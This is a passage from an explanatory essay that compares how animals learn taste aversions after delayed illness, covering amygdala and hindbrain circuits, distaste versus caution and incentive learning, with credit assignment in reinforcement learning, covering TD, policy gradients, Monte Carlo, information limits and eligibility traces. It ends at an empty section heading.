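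But something must make the flavour cells more responsive than their neighbours even after the flavour cells stop firing. Timothy Behrens, a neuroscientist at Oxford who did not take part in the work, told The Transmitter that these cells stop firing too soon to bridge the 30 minutes, so another signal has to do it. In the learning rule Δθᵢ = α · δ · zᵢ, the alarm resembles δ, since it is the same whatever the mouse has eaten. The alarm does not supply zᵢ, a record in each cell of whether it was active during the meal. This record is called an eligibility trace, and it would have to last far longer than the traces researchers have found at synapses, which last seconds.

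Zimmerman and colleagues propose that the enzyme protein kinase A (PKA) starts this trace. PKA activates CREB, a protein that regulates certain genes and affects how easily a neuron fires. Earlier work suggests that amygdala neurons with more active CREB at the time of learning are more likely to become part of the memory. To test whether new flavours start this process, the researchers put a fluorescent PKA sensor in the central amygdala of 13 mice and measured its light through an optical fibre. PKA activity rose strongly when the mice first drank Kool-Aid and hardly at all when they drank it on the next two days.

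This would explain why animals blame new foods. But each rise lasted only tens of seconds, and the delay was 1,800 seconds. Zimmerman and colleagues presume that the later effects on CREB, genes and excitability last far longer, but they did not measure them. They also did not block PKA to see whether the reactivation would fail. Because the fibre collected light from many cells at once, these recordings cannot show whether PKA rose mainly in the flavour cells.

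Some older results do not fit the proposal well. Lamprecht, Hazvi and Dudai reported in 1997 that long-term memory of a taste aversion requires CREB in the amygdala but short-term memory does not. Koh, Thiele and Bernstein reported in 2002 that inhibiting PKA likewise disrupts only the long-term memory. If an animal needed PKA and CREB to carry the flavour across the delay, we would expect blocking either one to impair short-term memory too. These results fit a role in storing the aversion better than a role in bridging the delay, although this could depend on the delay's length.

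Two later preprints suggest that the hindbrain helps to mark the cells while the animal is still eating. Jarvie, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety*, monitored individual CGRP neurons and found two kinds. When mice drank a liquid meal, 23% of the neurons became active within seconds of the first lick, and their activity faded when the licking stopped. Lithium chloride activated 43%, but only 4% responded to both, compared with the roughly 10% expected if the two responses were unrelated.

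Jarvie and colleagues then silenced CGRP neurons only while mice drank a new sweet solution, and let the neurons work normally during the illness that followed. The mice drank as much as usual but did not learn the aversion. The researchers suggest that CGRP activity during the meal may tag cells in the central amygdala so that the sickness signal can reactivate them later. This activity could not be the whole tag, because these CGRP neurons also respond to familiar food, and they respond in much the same way to fat, sugar, sweetener and salty water. The information that distinguishes grape from water, or new food from familiar food, must come from elsewhere.

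The discovery of two kinds of CGRP neuron also changes the interpretation of the earlier experiments. Destroying all the CGRP neurons removes both those that respond to eating and those that respond to sickness, so the loss of either kind could explain the poor learning that follows. Inhibiting the fibres starting just before the lithium injection provides better evidence that the sickness signal itself matters, because the meal was already over. A laser aimed at the whole population probably activates both kinds, and it might reactivate the flavour cells partly by imitating a meal. But lithium, which mostly activates the sickness kind, also reactivated the flavour cells.

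In the other preprint, *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026) propose a different candidate for the trace. They studied parabrachial neurons that release acetylcholine, which can change how excitable other neurons are for much longer than an ordinary nerve signal lasts. These neurons overlap with the CGRP neurons. They release acetylcholine into the central amygdala when a mouse drinks something new, and again when it feels ill. In brain slices, acetylcholine activated many central amygdala cells and made them respond more to glutamate, the transmitter that CGRP neurons use to excite them. This increased response lasted long enough to fit this kind of learning. When the researchers used genetic methods to reduce the acetylcholine, mice learned the aversion less well, and important signs of change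 in the amygdala disappeared.

This evidence is more direct than the evidence for PKA, because removing the proposed trace impaired learning. But acetylcholine acts widely across the central amygdala, so it seems better suited to keeping the region receptive than to marking the cells that respond to one flavour. It might work with PKA or some other change inside the cells that fired during the meal.

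All this evidence also applies more easily to a half-hour delay than to the six or twelve hours over which rats have learned. If flavour cells have already gone quiet by 30 minutes, continuous firing is unlikely to explain learning over six hours. But Zimmerman and colleagues did not record at longer delays, and a trace that survives for half an hour might not last for six hours.

### Would any unpleasant signal do?

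Palmiter told Science News that mice fail to learn if even a minute passes between pulling a lever and getting a treat. They can learn from sickness after a longer delay, but an experiment on another part of the brain suggests that this isn't true of every signal that can put a mouse off a food.

In *A midbrain circuit for high-fat-food induced conditioned taste aversion*, Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used light to stimulate neurons in the median raphe region of the midbrain. Mice found this unpleasant and avoided the side of a box where it happened. If they were stimulated while eating a new high-fat food, they ate less of that food the next day. Stimulation 30 minutes before or after the meal had no effect.

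Stimulating CGRP neurons, by contrast, worked when it began half an hour after the drink. The two laboratories used different foods, patterns of light and tests, so this is only a rough comparison. Still, it suggests that a signal can be unpleasant, and can even create a food aversion, without being able to create one to an earlier meal. Bridging that delay may require particular pathways, such as the one from CGRP neurons to the central amygdala.

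Animals also learn to like foods that nourish them, even though the nourishment arrives after the meal. Zimmerman and colleagues speculate that signals of safety or reward could reactivate recent flavours in the same way. Ivan de Araujo, who studies communication between body and brain at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, told The Transmitter that CGRP neurons could not be responsible in that case, but that the general arrangement might be the same. It is uncertain whether people have the same circuit as mice. In some studies of primates, cells that respond to sickness seem to send signals first to the thalamus and the insula, and only then to the amygdala.

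## What does the aversion change, and what does it leave alone?

Most of the experiments described so far measured how much an animal drank. A rat that drinks less saccharin after an illness might find the taste disgusting, or it might still like the taste but expect it to cause another illness. It could drink the same amount in both cases.

### Distaste and caution

In the 1970s, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren devised the *taste reactivity test*, which can tell these apart. Grill (2014), in *Ingestive Classics*, recalls that they needed a way to study rats with extensive brain damage, which no longer sought out food. They ran a tube into the front of a rat's mouth, delivered a tiny amount of liquid, and reviewed video of its face frame by frame. Sugar made the rats lick and swallow. Bitter quinine made them gape and get rid of it. Because the experimenter puts the liquid in the rat's mouth,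 even a cautious rat has to taste it.

When Grill and Norgren made rats ill with lithium chloride after sugar, the rats later gaped at sugar exactly as other rats gape at quinine. The illness had attached an existing reaction to a different taste. The rats did not need to learn the movement, because even rats whose hindbrain had lost contact with the forebrain could lick at sugar and gape at quinine.

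Marcia Pelchat and Paul Rozin found a similar difference in people in 1982. People who had felt sick or vomited after eating a food ate less of it and came to dislike it. Those who had suffered cramps, gas or diarrhoea also ate less of the food, but still described it as tasty. Pelchat and Rozin found a similar pattern in people with food allergies, according to Bernstein (1994), *Development of food aversions during illness*. People whose allergic reaction included nausea disliked the taste of the food, while those who got only hives or mouth sores avoided it but wished they could eat it. Pelchat and Rozin called avoidance with dislike "distaste" and avoidance without dislike "danger".

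The following year Pelchat, Grill, Rozin and Jacobs looked for the same distinction in rats. They paired a sugary drink with lithium, with a shock to the feet, or with the discomfort that lactose causes in adult rats, which digest it poorly. All three groups came to avoid the drink to a similar degree, but only the lithium group gaped at it. (Garcia and Koelling's shocked rats had kept drinking sweet water. Rats can learn to avoid a taste that precedes shock, but they learn it more slowly.)

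In *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance*, Schier, Hyde and Spector (2019) point out that the groups in that experiment also differed in other ways. The lactose was in the drink itself, so those rats could limit their discomfort by drinking less, while the lithium rats got a fixed dose however much they drank. The researchers therefore gave all their rats the same saccharin solution, then infused lithium, lactose or harmless salt water directly into the small intestine. A high dose of lithium made rats avoid saccharin after one pairing and gape when it was put in their mouths. Most rats given lactose also learned to avoid saccharin, though usually more slowly, and they did not gape.

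However, five rats that received a fifth of the high lithium dose also avoided saccharin without a significant increase in gaping. Perhaps a mild illness of any kind produces caution and a severe one produces disgust. The main evidence against this comes from drugs. Ondansetron, which prevents nausea, stops rats from learning to gape after lithium but not from learning to avoid the taste. Drugs that disrupt the insular cortex, which includes the taste cortex, can weaken the avoidance but not the gaping. If disgust were only a stronger form of caution, no drug should be able to weaken the caution and leave the disgust intact. Schier and colleagues still consider the question open.

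The evidence that nausea plays a special role in people's food dislikes is also less clear than it first seemed. In *No unique role of nausea attributed to eating a food*, Knibb, Smith and colleagues found that students who named a food they disliked blamed nausea or vomiting more than other symptoms. But nausea did not stand out among members of the public who first listed their symptoms and the foods responsible, and answered questions about dislike only on a later occasion. People may remember nausea more readily than other symptoms when they try to explain a dislike.

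It is well established that an animal can avoid a taste without being disgusted by it, but less certain that only nausea causes the disgust. Either way, two bad outcomes can reduce drinking by the same amount even if only one of them makes the drink disgusting. That difference would be lost if each outcome were represented only by a reward of −1.

### Working for a food that has become disgusting

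*Preference vs Aversion*, from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, describes how the psychologist Anthony Dickinson ate watermelon for the first time, drank red wine soon afterwards, and fell mildly ill. He woke up thirsty the next day and walked back to the melon stall. His appetite faded when he saw the slices, and when he managed a bite, he found he could no longer stand watermelon. It is odd that he set out to buy melon if the illness had already put him off it.

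Adams, Balleine and Dickinson studied the same puzzle in rats. In the most relevant version, the rats first learn to press a lever for a food, and the experimenters then use lithium to make them averse to that food. Only some of the rats then get a chance to taste the food again. Finally, all the rats return to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

According to a summary by Schier and colleagues, rats that had tasted the food again pressed the lever far less, while those that had not kept pressing vigorously. The lever must deliver no food during the test, because a rat that earned some would taste it and discover that it had become disgusting.

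The rats that stopped pressing had never received the food from the lever after it became disgusting to them. They must have combined their knowledge that the lever produces this food with their separately learned aversion to it. The other rats knew just as much about the lever and had been through the same illness, but the aversion did not affect their pressing. So an aversion to a food does not immediately lower the preference for every action that leads to it.

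Balleine and Dickinson's explanation, called *incentive learning*, is that a rat has to experience how a food now tastes before it learns that the food is no longer worth working for. The illness changes the rat's reaction to the taste, and tasting the food again changes its value as a goal. Some support comes from experiments with ondansetron. If rats receive the drug when the food is paired with lithium, their later lever pressing falls less. The drug also prevents gaping, so rats may learn from their disgust to stop working for the food.

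*Preference vs Aversion* concludes that animals have at least two motivational systems. Aversion, hunger and thirst directly affect responses to things that are present, such as a melon the animal can see, while preferences guide the animal's actions toward a goal. This raises the problem of how the two systems usually come to agree.

The essay *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* suggests a different reason for the delay in updating. It starts from an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge in which a stick came out of a wall for eight seconds before a jet of very salty water hit the rat's mouth. The rats learned to avoid the stick. Robinson and Berridge then injected them with chemicals that make rats crave salt, and the rats almost immediately ran to the stick and gnawed it. They had never been short of salt before, so they could not have learned from experience that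 salt is good when they are short of it.

According to the essay, the brain predicts bodily reactions such as salivation, and innate circuits judge those predictions by the body's current needs. But the predictions fade quickly if the food is several seconds or several actions away. The stick came just before the salt, whereas a rat that presses a lever still has to walk to the food tray and open its flap. In one of Balleine's experiments, rats that had learned to press the lever while hungry kept pressing it when full, but seldom opened the flap. The change in appetite affected the action nearer the food without any further learning.

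These experiments changed hunger and salt balance, so they are only indirect evidence about sickness. If the same explanation applies, Dickinson walked to the stall because the disgust was too remote to influence his plan, and he lost his appetite when the melon was in front of him. Incentive learning explains the lever results more directly, because they depended on retasting. It explains the flap results less well, unless different actions draw on different stored values.

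Schier and colleagues found another case in which illness affected drinking and working for a drink differently. They made rats lick a dry spout more and more times for each small sip of saccharin, and recorded when the rats gave up. Rats that had received the high dose of lithium gave up earlier than controls, but rats that had received lactose did not. Two of the lactose rats worked as hard as the controls even though they refused saccharin from a bottle. There were only six lactose rats, and a small sip may have seemed safer than a whole bottle. But the result suggests that "a preference for saccharin" can mean several things, and that an illness may change only some of them.

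### Does the food taste different?

An animal with an aversion must still be able to recognise the food, but the aversion might change how the food tastes to it. Neuroscientists have looked for such a change in the taste cortex. In a widely used model developed by Donald Katz, activity there first reflects which taste is in the mouth, then mainly whether the animal finds it acceptable.

In *Neural coding in gustatory cortex reflects consumption decisions*, Raymond, Chapman and colleagues (2026) followed 2,098 neurons in the taste cortex of 15 mice before and after some of them learned an aversion to salt. Eight mice drank lithium chloride, which tastes much like ordinary salt but made them ill, and the other seven drank ordinary salt. Two days later, the eight that had been ill were averse to ordinary salt. Salt still activated about as many of their neurons as before, and about as strongly,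 but in a different pattern. Neurons that had responded most to salt now barely responded to it, while neurons that had responded most to quinine began to respond to salt as well.

The researchers also trained a program to recognise four tastes from activity recorded before the illness. After the illness, it identified salt correctly only 13% of the time in the averse mice, compared with 40% in the controls. Guessing would be correct about 25% of the time. The program often classified salt as quinine or citric acid.

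This does not mean that salt now tasted bitter. Before any illness, the thirsty mice readily drank a very weak quinine solution but refused a strong one, although both are bitter. The weak solution also produced a pattern more like the one for sugar than like the one for strong quinine. Similar patterns in these recordings therefore seem to mean that the mouse treats two liquids alike, regardless of how they taste. That would fit a change in the later, acceptability phase. Raymond and colleagues could not test this directly, because they measured one peak response over five seconds of licking, which combined the phases.

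Raymond and colleagues also report that the cortex still carried information about which taste was present. A second program, trained on data from all the days, identified tastes about equally well in the two groups (41% of cases in averse mice and 43% in controls). This is only modest evidence that the cortex still distinguished tastes after the illness, because the data included days before it. But they also found neurons after the illness that responded narrowly to salt and others that responded narrowly to quinine.

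The researchers then repeatedly offered salt to four of the averse mice until they drank it normally. As the aversion disappeared, the pattern for salt moved back towards those for the liquids the mice accepted. The pattern follows what the mouse is willing to drink, but it is hard to tell whether the pattern causes the decision or results from it. Taste cortex is probably not needed for the simplest judgements, since rats with extensive damage there still lick at sugar and gape at quinine.

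In *LTD at amygdalocortical synapses as a novel mechanism for hedonic learning*, Haley, Bruno and colleagues (2020) found weaker connections that may contribute to this shift. The nerve fibres involved carry information about how pleasant a taste is from the basolateral amygdala to the taste cortex. The basolateral amygdala is next to the central amygdala, where sickness reactivates flavour cells. The researchers trained rats to avoid sucrose, took slices of their brains, and activated the fibres with light. The resulting current in cortical neurons averaged 73 picoamperes, compared with 135 in control rats that had received lithium the night before they drank sucrose.

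The researchers then found a pattern of light pulses that weakened these synapses in just over half of their recordings from control rats. When they used this pattern on living rats after a drink of sucrose, instead of making them ill, the rats' preference for sucrose fell. This is strong evidence that the weakening helps cause the change in behaviour. The lower preference could still reflect either distaste or caution, and other connections may change too.

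### How far an aversion spreads

Raymond and colleagues also tested whether an aversion to salt changes how much mice drink of other liquids. They offered sugar, citric acid, potassium chloride, weak and strong quinine, and water, but the averse mice differed significantly from the control mice only in how much salt they drank. Patterns in the taste cortex, however, suggested that potassium chloride and citric acid had also become slightly less acceptable, which fits earlier findings that an aversion to ordinary salt can spread to other salts and to acids.

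An aversion may spread much further at first. Wu and colleagues reported in 2021 that a new aversion extends to other tastes and takes several hours to narrow to the one that preceded the illness. The modelling study *Cell-Type-Specific Synaptic Scaling Mechanisms Differentially Contribute to Associative Learning* explains how this could happen. In the model, connections between neurons that are active together strengthen quickly during the illness, so other tastes that use some of the same connections become aversive too. The aversion then narrows as a slower process, *synaptic scaling*, adjusts all of a neuron's connections together to bring its activity back to a normal level.

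A general adjustment can make a memory more specific, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an animal refuses any taste that produces a signal above 6. After an illness, saccharin produces a signal of 12 and salt produces 7, so the animal refuses both. If scaling reduces every connection by a fifth, the signals become 9.6 and 5.6, and the animal refuses only saccharin. In the model, the result also depends on inhibitory neurons, and scaling some of their connections works against the narrowing. In artificial networks, learning about one input can similarly change the response to others, but many of these networks have no such slow correction.

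The narrowing does not always happen by itself. *Strong Aversive Conditioning Triggers a Long-Lasting Generalized Aversion* (Ramos, Wu and Turrigiano, 2022) reports that strong conditioning against one taste made animals avoid salt as well, for at least two weeks. Synapses in the taste cortex also became stronger and stayed that way. When the animals tasted salt repeatedly, they soon accepted it again, and the strengthening reversed. Haley and colleagues had found weaker synapses after an aversion, but they tested inputs from the amygdala specifically, and different inputs to the same region can change in opposite directions.

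The broad aversion is useful while the animal can't yet be sure which foods resemble the poison, but the animal may have to eat a harmless food several times before it stops avoiding it. Bernstein notes that healthy people with varied diets can usually eat something else, but that fussy eaters with a long illness may come to avoid one food after another and end up eating too little.

Some effects go beyond food preferences. According to the review *Cannabinoids As Potential Treatment for Chemotherapy-Induced Nausea and Vomiting*, rats gape when they return to a place where they felt sick. People who drank a particular beverage before chemotherapy can feel nauseous when they encounter it again. Bernstein notes that knowing the true cause of the illness does not prevent an aversion.

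The eater who was sick at six may therefore refuse several dishes that evening and only one by the end of the week, though a severe illness could leave a wider aversion. The eater will still recognise the dish, and will probably like toast and coffee as much as before. But the change in liking may not affect the eater's plans straight away, so they could set out for the same restaurant and lose all appetite when the plate arrives.

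## Why is a long delay hard when the learner gets one number per step?

A rat can learn to avoid a food after one illness. After one illness, the program in the opening example, which corrected its estimates with one-step TD errors, learned only that being on the sofa at 5:59 was slightly bad. To see how many more illnesses it needs, suppose it eats the same dish for lunch every day and spends every afternoon going through the same 360 states, each of which includes a memory of lunch. The reward is −1 at six o'clock and 0 before then.

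### One minute further back per illness

With a learning rate α of 0.1 and no discounting (γ = 1), the first illness lowers the estimate for 5:59 to −0.1. On the second afternoon, the learner moves from 5:58 to 5:59, which it now expects to be bad. The TD error is 0 + (−0.1) − 0 = −0.1, so the estimate for 5:58 falls by a tenth of that, to −0.01. On the third afternoon, the estimate for 5:57 falls to −0.001. Each illness lowers the estimate for a state one minute earlier, so the estimate for the meal first falls at the 360th illness.

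That first correction is α³⁶⁰, or 10⁻³⁶⁰, which most computer programs would round to zero. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved that, in general, the first correction shrinks by a factor of α for every step between a state and the reward, and concluded that the number of updates TD needs grows exponentially with the delay.

A tiny first correction doesn't imply this on its own, because later corrections are larger. In the example, the estimate for noon reaches half its true value after about 3,600 illnesses. The news has 360 steps to travel, and each illness moves the bulk of it back by about a tenth of a step. Doubling the delay would only double the number of illnesses. Arjona-Medina and colleagues make the exponential claim for learners whose path varies at random. For a fixed path like this one, they cite an earlier result that the number of updates grows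 faster than the square of the delay. (Each illness here involves 360 updates, so 3,600 illnesses make about 1.3 million.)

Some of the slowness comes from the order of the updates. The learner updates its estimate of each state's value as it passes through, using an estimate for the next state that dates from an earlier episode. *ReversedQ* (2026) removes this lag by updating the states in reverse order after the episode ends. *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (2018) does the same with stored episodes. In its small example, an agent that has stored one roundabout path finds the shortest route to the reward after five updates.

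A backward pass could carry the −1 from six o'clock to noon after a single illness, but only with a learning rate of 1. At 0.1, each state would receive a tenth of the correction given to the state after it, and noon would again change by 10⁻³⁶⁰. But a learning rate of 1 also erases the old estimate, so one unlucky afternoon outweighs any number of good ones. The pass also lowers the estimate for every state in between, including the one in which the eater made toast. No real afternoon repeats minute by minute, so a better estimate for last Tuesday at 2:17 helps only if the learner can recognise a similar situation later.

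### What discounting leaves of the penalty

So far γ has been 1. With discounting, the true value of eating the dish is −γ³⁵⁹. For γ = 0.99 that is about −0.027, and for γ = 0.999 it is about −0.70.

The lower discount factor could lead to the wrong choice even if the learner knew exactly what had made it ill. If the taste of the dish brings an immediate reward of 0.05, the total is 0.05 − 0.027, which is positive, so the learner should order the dish again. The fault is in the goal rather than in credit assignment, because a discount factor of 0.99 per minute gives very little weight to what happens in the evening.

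How much a discount factor shrinks a delayed penalty also depends on the length of each step. If each step lasted a second instead of a minute, a factor of 0.999 would leave less than a billionth of the penalty.

### The whole afternoon gets the blame

*Policy gradient* methods don't need to pass news back from state to state. They change the policy directly, making each action more or less likely in proportion to the return that followed it. In REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, the parameters of the policy change by

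Δθ = α Σₜ Gₜ ∇log π(Aₜ|Sₜ)

where ∇log π(Aₜ|Sₜ) is the direction that makes action Aₜ more likely. A negative return reverses it.

The choice of lunch now gets its full correction after the first illness, but so does every other action that afternoon. Without discounting, the return is −1 from every minute of the afternoon, so ordering the dish, drinking the coffee, answering the telephone and making toast all become less likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which a robot reaches a goal after ten actions. All ten become more likely, even if some were irrelevant and one was a mistake that the robot later made up for. Discounting makes the eater's problem worse, because the toast at half past five then gets a signal of −0.75, about 28 times as large as the dish's −0.027.

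Over many afternoons, the false blame tends to cancel out. For example, an eater might toss a coin every minute to choose "yes" or "no", and fall ill exactly when one particular choice out of the 360 is "yes". After a sick day, REINFORCE makes every choice the eater made that day less likely by the same amount. The harmful choice was "yes" on every sick day, so its changes add up, while a harmless choice was "yes" on only about half of them, so its changes mostly cancel. If the learning rate is small, nine illnesses move the harmful choice by nine units and a typical harmless one by about three, in either direction.

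But there are 359 innocent choices, and the squares of their useless changes add up to more than the square of the useful change until the 359th illness. The useless changes do no harm in this example because the innocent choices don't affect the reward, but they would matter to an eater who wanted to keep enjoying coffee.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) derives a general upper bound on the variance of the policy gradient. If the reward for the outcome stays between 0 and 1 however long the task is, the variance grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. A learner may therefore need to average over more episodes before each update when the task is longer. The variance may grow more slowly than the bound allows, however, and in the control tasks the paper tested, the useful signal also grew with the length of the task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) warns that no multiplier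 based on length alone applies in every case, since the variance also depends on how the effects of different actions are correlated and on what the learner subtracts from the return.

Learners usually subtract the return they expected. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that this adds no bias and typically reduces the variance. The coin-tossing eater expects −0.5, so a sick day counts as −0.5 and a healthy day as +0.5. The learner now learns from healthy days too, and needs about half as many days to tell the choice that caused the illness from one that didn't.

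Subtracting the value of each state can help even more. Once the learner has eaten the dish, the state's value already includes the expected −1, so a later telephone call gets no blame. But this works only if the learner has already worked out those values.

### Counting the suspects

An ideal reasoner would learn more from each day than REINFORCE does. It could rule out every choice that was "no" on a sick day and every choice that was "yes" on a healthy day. Each day would therefore eliminate about half of the remaining false candidates. After n days, the expected number of false candidates left is 359/2ⁿ, which is about 0.7 after 9 days and about 0.04 after 13. The chance that only the true cause remains is about 50% after 9 days and 96% after 13.

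This calculation does not depend on the order or timing of the choices. The answer would be the same if the eater made all 360 choices in the last minute before falling ill. One-step TD therefore needs thousands of illnesses because of how the algorithm works, whereas the minimum of nine days comes from having 360 choices that could have caused the illness.

No other method could do much better, because identifying one cause among 360 takes log₂(360), or about 8.5 bits of information, and a sick-or-well outcome provides at most one bit per day on average. An eater who planned the choices instead of tossing coins would need nine days to be sure of identifying the cause.

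The outcome provides a full bit only if illness and health are equally likely. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives figures for other odds: about 0.81 bits if one result occurs two times in eight, and 0.54 bits if it occurs one time in eight. If the learner falls ill once in a hundred days, the outcome provides an average of 0.08 bits a day, and finding the cause among 360 equally likely possible causes takes more than a hundred days.

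*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon, 2021) defines the problem as this lack of information. The paper measures how much the agent's choice of action in a state changes the probabilities of the returns, averaged over the states the agent visits. If the eater tosses a coin to choose between the dish and the sandwich, the choice at noon carries one bit of information about the return. The other 359 choices carry none, because the return is already determined when the eater makes them, so the average is less than 0.003 bits per choice.

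Arumugam and colleagues show that rewards that are zero most of the time, which people often blame for the difficulty, can't be the whole explanation, because adding the same number to every reward removes the zeros without helping. If the eater got an extra +1 every minute, the return would be 360 on a healthy day and 359 on a sick one, and the cause of the illness would be just as hard to find. A reward that measures progress towards a goal helps, because different actions then lead to different returns. Their argument is theoretical, and they leave open how a learning algorithm should use it.

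The limit is one bit because the outcome has only two values, sick or well. A single number with more possible values can carry more information, up to three bits if it has eight equally likely values. If each of the 360 choices caused an illness of a different, recognisable severity, one number would be enough to identify the harmful choice after a single afternoon. Real illnesses do vary in severity, but severity also depends on the size of the meal and the health of the eater, so it probably adds much less information about the cause than in this example.

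### What the animal knows before it falls ill

Animals avoid most of this search because they start with far fewer than 360 possible causes. Suppose the eater had the dish, the coffee, the toast and a piece of chocolate. If only flavours can be to blame, there are four possible causes, and two bits are enough to choose among them. If only new flavours can be to blame, and only the dish was new, no bits are needed to identify the food, and the illness only has to trigger the learning.

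Some of this head start comes from evidence the animal has already gathered. The eater has had toast on hundreds of days without falling ill, and in the coin-tossing example a single healthy day clears every choice that was "yes". Kalat and Rozin's rats behaved rather like this, since one safe drink of a solution reduced later aversion to it about as much as seven did. However, real poisons don't cause illness every time, and rats can still learn to avoid familiar foods, so they evidently don't clear a food completely. Another part of the head start, the preference for flavours over sights and sounds, seems to be inborn, judging by the day-old pups.

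A program could have similar priors and still receive only one number per step. In the learning rule Δθᵢ = α · δ · zᵢ, its designer could make zᵢ large for new flavours and close to zero for telephone calls. The −1 would then lower the liking for the dish and change almost nothing else. But the designer would have to know in advance which kinds of event tend to cause which kinds of outcome.

### Bias and variance

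One-step TD can take thousands of illnesses to carry the penalty back to lunch. With the *Monte Carlo* method, the learner instead waits until six and compares its estimate for noon directly with the return it got. At the same learning rate of 0.1, the estimate falls to −0.1 after one illness and below −0.5 after seven.

This works well as long as nothing else affects the return. But if each of the 360 minutes also brings a small pleasure or annoyance, worth +0.1 or −0.1 at random, the sum of these has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √360, or about 1.9. The penalty for the illness is only 1, so chance alone can easily lower the return by more than the illness does.

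Statisticians divide the error of an estimate into *bias*, how far off it is on average, and *variance*, how much it scatters from one sample to the next. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the full return has no bias, but its variance is high because it adds up random rewards over the whole episode. The target for one-step TD has low variance because it contains only one random reward and one random change of state. However, it can be biased because it relies on the learner's current estimate of the next state's value.

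At noon, the Monte Carlo target has a bias of 0 and a variance of 3.6, so its expected squared error is 3.6. The TD target has a variance of only 0.01, but it starts close to 0 when the true value is −1, so its expected squared error is about 1.01. TD therefore looks better after one day. But averaging over more days reduces only the variance. After 90 afternoons, the Monte Carlo error has fallen to 0.04, while the TD error is still about 1 because the negative value has not yet propagated back to noon.

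With shorter delays, TD can need less data than Monte Carlo, as Sutton showed on a random walk with five states. Many methods mix the two kinds of target, using a setting called λ to control the mixture.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed a task to expose each weakness. In one, an agent can earn a chance of a large final reward by defusing a bomb, but it loses a little with each step towards the bomb and gains a little with each step away. TD methods struggle because they must pass the value of the large reward back through many states before it can outweigh the small ones. In the other task, the agent picks the left or right half of a branching tree and then moves through it at random, and every place it visits adds to the final score. One half is better on average, but Monte Carlo methods must detect this despite a great deal of chance variation in the scores. In both tasks, the standard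 methods fell further behind the researchers' own method as the delay grew.

The same trade-off limits how much raising the discount factor, γ, can help. A γ closer to 1 gives more weight to the penalty for the illness, but also to every other reward that afternoon. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) considers an extreme case in which the steps don't affect one another, so looking further ahead adds only noise.

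### Minutes or events

The number 360 came from dividing the afternoon into minutes. If the steps are events instead, the afternoon has five: the dish, the coffee, the walk, the quarrel and the toast. One-step TD then first lowers the dish's estimated value at the fifth illness, and the estimate reaches about half the correct value after roughly 50 illnesses. A discount factor of 0.99 per event leaves the dish with 96% of the penalty, and identifying which event caused the illness takes 2.3 bits.

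The learner needs a way to decide what counts as an event. Ramesh, Young and colleagues (2024) use predictability in *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. Their program learns to predict what comes next and tends to skip the states that it predicted with high probability. The method behaves like Monte Carlo in predictable stretches, where variance is low, and like one-step TD where chance plays a large part. If the predictions are poor, the method loses its advantage and becomes ordinary TD. An agent can also learn to treat a whole sequence of actions, such as fetching a key, as one long action. Pignatelli and colleagues explain that this makes credit assignment easier because there are fewer decisions between the cause and the outcome.

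Counting events helps less when the important event is hard to pick out. A slow gas leak in the kitchen, unlike a meal, has no clear beginning or end.

### Late outcomes, rare outcomes and many routes

Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish delay from sparse reward, which other authors often confuse with delay, and from the problem of many routes to one outcome. A late outcome can still depend reliably on what the agent did. If the dish always makes the eater sick six hours later, the reward is delayed, but the choice of lunch strongly affects it.

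Rewards are *sparse*, in the sense used here, when actions rarely affect the outcome. Suppose oysters make one eater in 500 ill, and do so within a minute. The delay is very short, but eating oysters nearly always leads to the same outcome as not eating them. Methods for carrying credit across hours would not help, because the learner has too few examples of oysters causing illness.

Their remaining difficulty arises when many routes lead to the same result. For example, nearly every lunch on the menu may leave the eater well. This makes it easy to stay healthy, but an eater who settles on the sandwich never learns that the soup was just as safe. If the sandwich later disappears from the menu, the eater has no good estimates for choosing another dish.

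Pignatelli and colleagues also divide delay into two kinds. In the first, an early action leads to reward only if the right actions follow it, as when an agent picks up a key and must later use it to open a door. In the second, the outcome arrives late, and nothing in between changes it much. Most of this section's examples are of the second kind, which makes them relatively easy.

*The Variance of Thought* (2026) shows how much harder learning from a delayed reward can be when later choices matter. If a learner gets a single reward at the end, the number of attempts it needs to find a good action grows only polynomially, but the number it needs to estimate that action's value accurately can grow exponentially with the steps that remain. Suppose the dish made the eater ill only when ten later coin tosses also came up heads. It would cause illness about once in 1,024 times the eater ordered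 it, and even a learner that already suspected the dish would need thousands of lunches to measure the risk.

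## How far back can eligibility traces reach?

One-step TD learning is slow because each error changes only the estimate for the state just before it. An *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent states or events, lets a single error change the estimates for all of them. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) credits the idea to Harry Klopf, who wrote about it in 1972, and the standard form to a 1981 paper by Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton.

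The algorithm that uses it is called TD(λ). Beside its estimate V(s) for each state, the learner keeps a second number z(s), the trace. At every step it first multiplies all the traces by γλ and adds 1 to the trace of the current state. Then it changes every estimate at once:

V(s) ← V(s) + α · δₜ · z(s)

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the traces fade. If λ is 0, they vanish after one step, which gives the one-step method. If λ is 1, they fade only through discounting. *Expected Eligibility Traces* (van Hasselt, Madjiheurem and colleagues, 2020) points out that the method then becomes a version of Monte Carlo that can learn during the episode. The computation per step is the same however long the delay.

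The same λ sets the mixture of TD and Monte Carlo targets. A learner could wait until evening and compare its estimate for noon with a weighted average of these targets. The n-step target counts the real rewards for n steps, then relies on an estimate, and has weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. From noon, only targets that look at least 360 steps ahead include the illness. Their combined weight is λ³⁵⁹, which is also noon's remaining trace when the illness comes, if γ is 1. Using traces and averaging targets produce the same total change if the estimates stay fixed until the episode ends.

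### The afternoon with a trace

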